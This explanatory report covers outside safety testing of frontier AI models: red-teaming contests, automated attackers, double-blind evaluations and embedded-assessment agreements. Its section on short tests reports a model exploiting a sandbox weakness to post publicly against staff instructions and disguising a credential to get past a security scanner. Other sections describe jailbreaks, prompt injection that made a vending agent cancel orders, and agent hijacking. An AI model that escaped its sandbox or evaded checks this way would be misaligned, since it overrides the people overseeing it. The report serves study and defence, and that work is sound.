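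Outside groups continued to test OpenAI's models in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and the UK AI Security Institute's work on the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, meaning how easily a monitor can notice the model's misbehavior.

### Reviewing a study that outsiders could not repeat

Gpt-oss required a different kind of outside help. OpenAI would not be able to add protections or withdraw access after publishing the model's weights, so its staff first tried retraining it for harmful uses themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes these experiments, which tested whether such training could raise the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. They used a near-final checkpoint of the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

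Outside groups reviewed OpenAI's methodology, critiquing its study design and its interpretation of the results. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They then questioned OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI then took their recommendations into account in its main experiments on gpt-oss.

OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or how they drew out dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

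| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a biology test | Corrected a version that overestimated performance and retested all models |
| Train the model on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors |
| Show how biology and cyber results change with more computing during the test | Did so for one evaluation |
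| State what computing, expertise and data the imagined attacker has | Defined the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from real inability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for "High" capability and explain ProtocolQA's role | Explained ProtocolQA's role but did not publish the criteria |

ProtocolQA received so much attention because it could affect the classification. OpenAI's o3 was already close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Correcting the test lowered the scores, while training the model on similar material would probably raise them. So METR was not only asking for changes that would make the model look more dangerous.

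By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth. It implemented only three of the other 11, for a total of eight of 17. OpenAI counted nine, perhaps because it included the partly addressed one. It adopted five of METR's seven ideas for drawing out dangerous abilities but only two of its six requests for more tests. Lack of time may explain some of the omissions, because a change that fits into 14 business days on its own may not fit alongside 16 others.

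The missing criteria are the most serious gap. OpenAI first told METR that it classifies models through a "holistic process", then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. Reviewers could therefore judge whether the experiments were strong enough to reveal a danger, but not whether the results should have counted as High. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers give concrete thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

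OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to it, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it, so its review is not an endorsement of the release.

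After the release, anyone could retrain gpt-oss and look for mistakes in OpenAI's conclusion. That is a useful check on the method, but it comes too late to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

### METR's work with Anthropic

METR has evaluated Anthropic's models since the first Claude in March 2023. In 2025 it also reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) describes unusually broad access. Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

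The internal critique may have been especially helpful, because it could show METR where the company's own specialists found the argument weak. But readers can't inspect any of this private evidence. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on it, so readers can at least see where they have to trust METR's judgment.

In March 2026, METR published a red-teaming exercise on the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents. The exercise examined the company's controls, which can matter as much as the model's behavior, because a model with a slight tendency to misbehave may be safe under good monitoring and dangerous without it.

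Outside assessments are hard to compare across companies because the access and the questions differ so much. According to METR (2025), its staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. A common standard would help readers tell whether a good result reflects a safer model or an evaluator with less access.

### Prize contests

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also runs the Arena, a website where people compete for prize money by getting AI models to break their rules. Arena competitors do piecework, as do participants in OpenAI's bio bounty.

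Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection attacks on AI agents, and the company planned to release new scenarios each week through November 2, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. If 1,000 people entered and spent 20 hours each, the sponsors would get 20,000 hours of work, or about 11 person-years, at an average of $15 an hour. But prizes usually go to a minority, so many entrants would earn nothing.

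About 15,000 people have joined the Arena's channel on the chat service Discord since 2024. That figure is an upper limit on the Arena's regular workforce. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now do the work, because attacking an agent requires more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Fredrikson thinks the community would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep it engaged.

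Contests can find talented people whom a developer would be unlikely to recruit from a résumé. The best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer in Melbourne. The company now offers training certificates and beginners' challenges, and can invite top performers to work on client projects. It also runs private arenas, sometimes with unprotected models, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

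In the first contest, in 2024, entrants broke some Chinese open models within minutes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, but skilled entrants could usually break them within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more resistant. The time to a first success roughly measures that progress, although it also depends on the number and skill of the entrants. Sponsors can use successful attacks to fix their models and write new tests, but a contest is a poor way to estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

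Agents that carry out attacks can also create risks outside the contest. Gray Swan runs its tests in simulated environments, and its staff and outside testers try to break out of them beforehand. A person must direct each agent, and the company bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

### Hiding the test from the developer

An evaluator's private test is useful only while models haven't seen the questions. But when an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer ordinarily receives the prompts in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep them, as OpenAI did for some GPT-5 testers, but they could still end up in training data by accident. The evaluator could avoid this by running its own copy of the model, but developers rarely hand over the weights, which are extremely valuable and could be dangerous if misused. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in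 *Double Blind Evals*, knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

Google tried another approach in a pilot it announced in August 2026. Its partners included OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. They ran the model and the test inside a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts everything in memory so that even the cloud company that owns the machine should be unable to read it.

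One party starts the enclave. The chip then issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and each party checks this against the software it agreed to. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted prompts. The enclave runs the test only after both parties have approved the code. It then sends the results to the recipients they chose and shuts down.

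Each party may also want to hide some of its code, but hidden code could secretly copy the other party's data. Trask and colleagues propose letting the parties black out the sensitive parts while software checks that those parts use only approved operations, so that each party can approve the other's code without seeing all of it. Adding two sets of numbers, for example, would be allowed because it can't send anything out.

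AVERI used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google released the year before. The prompts came from an unused reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. An earlier trial in 2024 used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

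AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. The public can therefore learn from the pilot how the method works, but not how safe Gemini is. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment. AVERI's funding policy does let it accept free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

The pilot fell short of the full design. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so the parties could not inspect or restrict every part. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm what it contains, and Google's own services sign and verify the fingerprint.

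The protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chipmaker won't work together against the user, but Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from whom the evaluators were hiding their prompts. Using another company's cloud could avoid this problem, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

Scaling up will also take work, because the pilot used a single processor and the largest models need many machines with encrypted connections between them. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the larger burden. Both need skilled people, so double-blind testing may at first increase the labor each assessment requires.

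Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google also works with specialized research labs, civil society groups and national AI safety institutes. Google does not present the method as a replacement for this other outside testing. Isaac, Messing and Lum expect secrecy to be most valuable for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments.

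Developers can still report results selectively when the prompts are hidden. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best performer. If all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the top score about two standard errors above the average. Readers would therefore need to know how many versions the developer had tested.

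The evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that the developer uploaded the right weights. One possible check is to give the sealed copy and the public product the same harmless prompts and compare the answers.

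## Does outside testing find what in-house testing misses?

No developer seems to have published a fair comparison of in-house and outside testing. Such a comparison would give an in-house team and an outside team the same version of a model, with equal time, access and budgets. Judges who didn't know which team had found each failure would merge duplicates and rate each failure by severity. The developer could then count the serious failures that only one team found and compare what they cost to find.

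Developers mostly publish examples of useful findings from outside testers. An example can show that an outsider found something serious, but not how often that happens. The developer chooses which findings to publish and has reason to prefer those it has already fixed. It also holds the only full list of what its staff already knew, so readers can't check whether an outsider's finding was new. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six red-teaming exercises through public reports. The reports included examples of the harmful behavior for only three of the exercises, and none gave a full account of the cost.

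### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose an in-house team finds 40 failures, an outside team finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. Together they have found 60. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from this kind of overlap, using a method called capture-recapture. The outside team found 10 of the in-house team's 40 failures, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all the model's failures too, its 30 must be a quarter of the total:

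40 × 30 / 10 = 120

That would leave about 60 failures undiscovered. The estimated total is rough because the overlap is so small, and its 95% interval runs from about 70 to 160. It also depends on how the judges match findings. If they counted five more pairs as the same weakness, the overlap would rise to 15 and the estimated total would fall to 80.

The method greatly underestimates the number of failures when both teams look in the same places. Suppose a model has 360 failures, of which 60 are easy to find and 300 require rare knowledge. If both teams search only among the easy ones and find 40 and 30, about 20 will overlap by chance. The formula then gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so they would conclude that only 10 remain instead of 310.

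Testers do sometimes crowd together like this. In Anthropic's 2022 study, some crowdworkers reused easy attacks. Sending outsiders to different areas avoids the crowding but makes the estimate too high instead. If the overlap fell to two failures, the formula would give 600 even for a model with only 120. The developer would do better to ignore that estimate and fix the 68 failures the teams had found.

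### Experts and crowds

Nobody seems to have given experts and crowdworkers the same task on the same model. In the cases Feffer and colleagues studied, crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and concentrated on risks that were easy to trigger. Specialists had looser limits and explored different risks in more detail, and two of the projects ran for six or seven months before release. None of the six exercises gave a crowd open-ended instructions and ample resources, so some of the experts' apparent advantage may come from having more time rather than more knowledge.

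Crowds also contain experts, and finding them may be the main use of a large crowd. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against AI agents. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, and a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate effect on the results. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance among 1,674 users of Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. One user made about 18% of all attempts, while 41% of users never solved a challenge.

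### People and automated attackers

Comparisons between people and software are more direct. Mulla and colleagues compared Crucible users who attacked by hand with those who used scripts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, compared contest entrants with a search program in which a language model kept revising its most promising attacks. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained a model to attack other models and tested it on scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

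| Setting | Measure | People | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible, 30 challenges, 2024–25 | Share of users' challenges that they solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Prompt injection contest, 29 scenarios, 2025 | Share of scenarios broken | 100% together; 75% for the best individual | 69% |
| GPT-Red against GPT-5.1, 2026 | Share of scenarios broken | 13% | 84% |

The Crucible result may partly reflect who chose to automate. Users decided whether to write scripts, and the more skilled ones were probably more likely to. Only 347 of roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairings involved any automation, and more than half of those also involved manual work. The researchers labeled every session of more than 1,000 requests as automated, so a very persistent manual user could have been misclassified. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, successful manual users often finished about five times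 faster than those who automated.

The winner of the 2025 contest depends on whether the program is compared with the human entrants as a group or individually. The group got credit for a scenario if any entrant broke it, while the program had one run at each. If one attacker has a 20% chance of breaking a scenario, ten equally skilled attackers working independently have an 89% chance of at least one success. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the program beat two of them, so it was already competitive with capable individuals. Nasr and colleagues expected that several independent runs would have improved its score.

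GPT-Red's lead is much larger. OpenAI trained it against models that were learning to resist it, using as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this type. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red teamers without this training, even when it wrote only one attack per scenario. GPT-5.5 did better when it could try an attack on the target and revise it, and GPT-Red did better still.

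OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many people attacked GPT-5.1 or how long they spent. Entrants in the original contest could move freely among 13 models, so perhaps few of them concentrated on this one. These differences make the size of the gap hard to interpret, but they seem unlikely to explain all 71 percentage points.

Automated attackers now seem able to find working attacks that people haven't already discovered. In November 2024, OpenAI wrote that they often reused known strategies or produced novel ones that didn't work. An early version of GPT-Red has since found a new class of prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. After OpenAI trained later models on such attacks, the rate fell below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the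 agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a product worth over $100 to sell also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

These comparisons mostly use tasks in which software can usually recognize success, such as making an agent send out private data. Even on these tasks, Nasr and colleagues needed human judges to settle appeals when the automatic scoring failed. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-Red could replace a physician looking for subtle errors in medical advice.

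### Outside teams and in-house teams

The tests of GPT-5.6 in mid-2026 come closest to comparing inside and outside teams on the same model in the same period. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running 80 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for a year, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work unchanged on many forbidden requests. With blocking turned off, the best attack it found barely reduced the model's score on a hacking benchmark, from 83.6% of tasks solved to 83.0%. Under the same attack, the model solved 10.0% of tasks with the initial safeguards on and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

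Even so, the UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours, which is good evidence that outside testers can add to a very large in-house search. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU hour, OpenAI's search would have cost about $1 million, far more than a few hours of an expert's time. But the institute's staff had years of experience and could see the safety monitor's reasoning, so the cost of those hours understates what they needed to succeed. OpenAI's search may also have removed the easier jailbreaks first.

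OpenAI doesn't report how many failures the automated search, the institute and four private red-teaming organizations had in common. Without that number, nobody outside the company can apply even the simple capture-recapture formula. The results also don't show whether the institute's testers found jailbreaks because they were outsiders or because they were highly skilled. OpenAI might have found the same jailbreaks by hiring them.

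The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, provides a clearer example of a new finding. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and attacked the released product in July 2025. It found two vulnerabilities that OpenAI calls novel. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

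CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI found these flaws in a product that OpenAI had already tested and released, so earlier testers had evidently missed them or failed to recognize their importance. One case can't show how often outsiders succeed, particularly since OpenAI chose to publicize it.

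Academic research gives a less selective picture of what people miss when they test their own work. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many of the attackers worked inside the industry, at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They seem to have succeeded because they designed each attack around the defense and put substantial resources into it, whereas the inventors had often reused old attacks. A developer could get some of this benefit from an internal team that didn't build the safeguards.

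Employees can also find things that outsiders miss. Anthropic's staff, for example, found a role-play attack that the company's crowdworkers had missed. Outside testers produced useful findings for OpenAI in the DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o campaigns, but without comparable in-house results, it is unclear which group did better.

### Short tests and late changes

A campaign may end long before testers run out of failures to find. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successful attacks were still rising in proportion to attempts at the close, which suggests that another week would have produced many more. The later successes may not have exposed new weaknesses, however, because the researchers identified strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

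Rare failures are easy to miss in a short test. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 1,000, testers who run 500 independent sessions have a 61% chance of never seeing it. Once the product has millions of users, someone will see it almost immediately.

OpenAI had a related problem with a model it built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's chat service, but it instead followed the task's instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the public internet,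 and then made the submission.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into disguised pieces and put it back together while the program was running. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions rather than single actions, and then restored limited access. These failures are poor evidence for hiring outsiders, because the company discovered them through its own monitored use, but they do support testing over longer periods and in realistic work. An outside expert with 10 hours and an ordinary chat window would probably also have missed them, while an evaluator embedded in the company might have had a chance to see them.

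A developer can also change the safeguards after the outsiders have finished, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) records that the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak drew forbidden help from the model on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final setup worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem.

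OpenAI released the model anyway. It said the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. But the card describes those campaigns separately from the institute's work, so this doesn't show that the launch version blocked the institute's jailbreak. Blocking known attacks is also weaker evidence than blocking new ones by the same people.

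Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticized the release because the public had only OpenAI's word that the repairs worked. It described a private company "grading its own homework", while accepting that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe. The criticism seems fair, because the first jailbreak had taken less than a working day and a short delay might have given the institute time to try again. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think its other protections, such as banning accounts that trigger repeated alarms, were enough, but an outside check of the final version would have been stronger evidence than another assurance from the company.

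### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming verges on security theater, making people feel safer without doing much to protect them, when companies or governments present it as an answer to every risk. They found that developers used the term for very different activities, had no common standard for reporting them and often gave few details of how they fixed the problems. Outsiders therefore had trouble telling whether the fixes were adequate.

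Their strongest evidence is that all six exercises found problematic behavior and none led to a decision against release. They suggest this is because conflicting interests may keep employees from ever recommending that a product be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to block it. If no finding could delay a launch, red teaming can't serve as a test of whether the launch should happen.

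The six cases come from the early years of generative AI and rely on what organizations chose to disclose, so they can't show that red teaming never affects a release. In every case, red teaming uncovered harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and Feffer and colleagues don't conclude that the practice is useless.

Practitioners reply that their findings change products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* acknowledges the skepticism and answers it with cases from Microsoft's own work. OpenAI's 2025 account describes repairs more fully. Between May and August, the UK institute sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports on its biological safeguards. In response, OpenAI changed product settings, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained classifiers. By the end, the institute could still find universal attacks, but only with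 sophisticated techniques that set off so many alarms that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

This is a good answer to the claim that red teaming is only for show, but a weaker one to the complaint about release decisions, because a developer can fix a dozen faults and still launch on the planned date. GPT-5.5 launched even though an outside check was unfinished. OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows that a company will sometimes stop using a model when it sees failures, but OpenAI was acting on its own observations, and the pause concerned internal access.

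*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent supports this point because it combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a weakness in the AI. A team that tested only the model's answers would have missed it. Evaluators who work in both software security and AI may be more valuable than more people writing prompts.

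### What automation leaves for outside testers

Software now does much of the repetitive work of attacking models. OpenAI ran new rounds of attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its latest automated attackers. Better training also leaves fewer easy failures for people to find. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers have nevertheless kept paying human testers. OpenAI says it will use GPT-Red alongside human and third-party red teaming. Reflection reports that the prompt injection contest that began in late 2025 ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. This continued spending is only indirect evidence of value, since companies may also sponsor contests for publicity or to satisfy regulators, but a developer that found the contests useless had several chances to stop.

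The division between human and automated testing is also becoming less clear. The private organizations that tested GPT-5.6 used both, and CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Outside experts who can direct such tools should be able to test much more in the same number of hours, while people who can only write variations on familiar jailbreaks will probably find less work.

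People still have an advantage where somebody must decide what to look for or whether an answer is dangerous. GPT-Red starts with a goal, a description of what the attacker can control and a rule for success. A biosecurity specialist may have to work out all of these before testing. This advantage may shrink, because Wallace and colleagues created many of their training scenarios by converting existing capability tests into attack exercises.

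Automated testing can't provide an outside check while the developer owns the attacker. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company to prevent misuse. That is sensible, but independent evaluators can't use it to test the company's safety claims. After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An evaluator with a different attacker, or a skilled person with a new idea, could show whether the model also resists methods it wasn't trained against.

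## Who controls what outside evaluators may see and say?

Outside evaluators need access to a developer's model to test its safety claims, and they need the freedom to publish if the public is to learn the results. The developer normally controls both through a contract. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with them.

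### What OpenAI's contracts let it prevent

The excerpts seem to come from at least two versions of the agreement. One calls the outsider a "Supplier" and gives OpenAI more control, while another calls it a "Researcher" and has more exceptions. An evaluator's rights therefore depend on which version it signs.

The supplier version covers the work product, which is whatever the evaluator creates or discovers on the job, such as test results or a list of weaknesses. The evaluator either keeps the right to use this material for research and teaching or gets it back from OpenAI under a license. Evaluators who owned their work wouldn't need a license, so OpenAI presumably owns it under some contracts. Either way, the use must be noncommercial, which lets OpenAI stop a testing firm from selling what it learned about an OpenAI model to other customers.

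The evaluator must also get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit it to those grounds or set a deadline. OpenAI could therefore block a report by refusing approval or by delaying it, since a report on a model matters much less once a newer model has replaced it. OpenAI has approved some substantial reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. Its account doesn't include the number of reports it refused or delayed.

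The contract makes results from unreleased models confidential. Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on its status on the date the evaluator proposes to publish, so waiting for the launch can make publication easier. But the definition covers every version and snapshot of a model, and the public rarely gets early checkpoints or helpful-only versions. If a biologist finds that a helpful-only model gives dangerous advice that the launched product refuses to give, that finding stays confidential after the launch unless OpenAI agrees to release it. The clause keeps hazardous details private, but it also lets OpenAI withhold evidence that a product is safe only because its safeguards are working.

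A broader clause also makes confidential almost anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, all of the work product, and the terms of the contract. The evaluator may use this information only to do the job. This lets OpenAI stop an evaluator from passing OpenAI's plans to a competitor, which is reasonable, but keeping the contract's terms secret is harder to justify. If an evaluator can't say what its contract prevented it from examining or reporting, readers may take a gap in the report as a sign that there was nothing to find.

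The researcher version is looser. Most information stops being confidential after two years, though trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. What an evaluator learned from OpenAI in July 2025, just before the GPT-5 launch, could stay confidential until July 2027, even though OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. Noncommercial research based on the public version of a model needs no approval. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts includes an exception for an evaluator who wants to warn the public about a danger.

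OpenAI's promise never to make payment depend on results appears in its list of principles, not in the contract excerpts.

### From pilots to pledges

Under these contracts, evaluators tested a company's models from the outside. In March 2026, one METR employee instead spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

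After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the models had behaved. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

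Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, so outsiders could verify whether it followed its stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on September 12, 2026, by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

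Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for how the work should run. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. Each case also states its assumptions and remaining uncertainties. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to its conditions. OpenAI wrote that assessors' access should let them "challenge our assumptions" and find risks the company had missed.

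OpenAI also expected several assessors to take different parts of the work according to their expertise. That is a sensible way to divide a large job, but a specialist with access to only one part can't follow something odd they notice there into another part, as an employee often can.

"Employee-like" access is ambiguous, because employees of a large company don't see everything either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* offers a more precise standard. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. If they asked for more, the developer would have to provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing. In a narrowly scoped assessment, by contrast, the evaluator has to justify each request.

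### The four agreements of November 2026

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | What it examines | Access | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some employees | The public, in two reports |
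| METR | In phases, starting with one training run | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including what its own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | The public, after redactions; an OpenAI oversight committee, in full |
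| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI | Problems in training runs, found by analyzing a model's internal workings | The internals of models, through Goodfire's own platform | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some findings for the public |

Apollo's pilot is much larger than METR's first one at Anthropic. Six people working full-time for four months would supply about 24 person-months of labor, more than 30 times what one person supplies in three weeks.

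Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that it has not happened while OpenAI's staff used the models, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that first-stage access includes records of how staff intervened in training and access to researchers who can explain the context. Testing the first claim requires this access because an outsider with only the finished model can't see what training rewarded.

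Transluce has published its terms in more detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access as the work proceeds. OpenAI decides on each request, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

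OpenAI's rules for the pilots also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, when evaluators may not take certain work after an assessment. A ban on joining a competitor protects the developer's secrets, while a ban on joining the developer protects the public, because an evaluator who hopes for a job there may write a gentler report. The details matter because the field is small. METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule that kept its staff away from competitors for a year would leave it with far fewer people to send.

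### Redactions and conversations with staff

All the assessors can publish findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information. Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavorable. Suppose Apollo concludes that one part of training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and the proof is in confidential training data. OpenAI could have the data removed, but Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain how much the missing evidence matters.

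Readers would then have to trust Apollo's judgment, which is better than having only OpenAI's word but worse than seeing the evidence. A report can still have an effect under these terms. Redactions removed most of the most informative evidence from METR's November 5, 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic, but according to NPR, the report still raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI and led to calls for regulation.

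In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right. These rights are probably the most important improvement on the 2025 excerpts, which made the contract terms themselves confidential. A reader who knows that OpenAI refused access to a set of transcripts can at least treat a reassuring conclusion with more caution.

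Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. Meta-transparency only partly solves this problem. Much of the case for embedded assessments rests on the danger that a model could do damage inside a company before release. If Transluce finds the most worrying behavior in an internal model, it can't tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report and could act on the finding, but outsiders would have no way to judge whether it had acted well.

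OpenAI can also ask for time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit in the meantime, but less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own safety case, since publishing that would not help attackers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every three months and a narrow right to redact, with the evaluator stating whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Apollo's and Transluce's redaction terms are fairly close to that recommendation, but neither pilot provides for quarterly reports.

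Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

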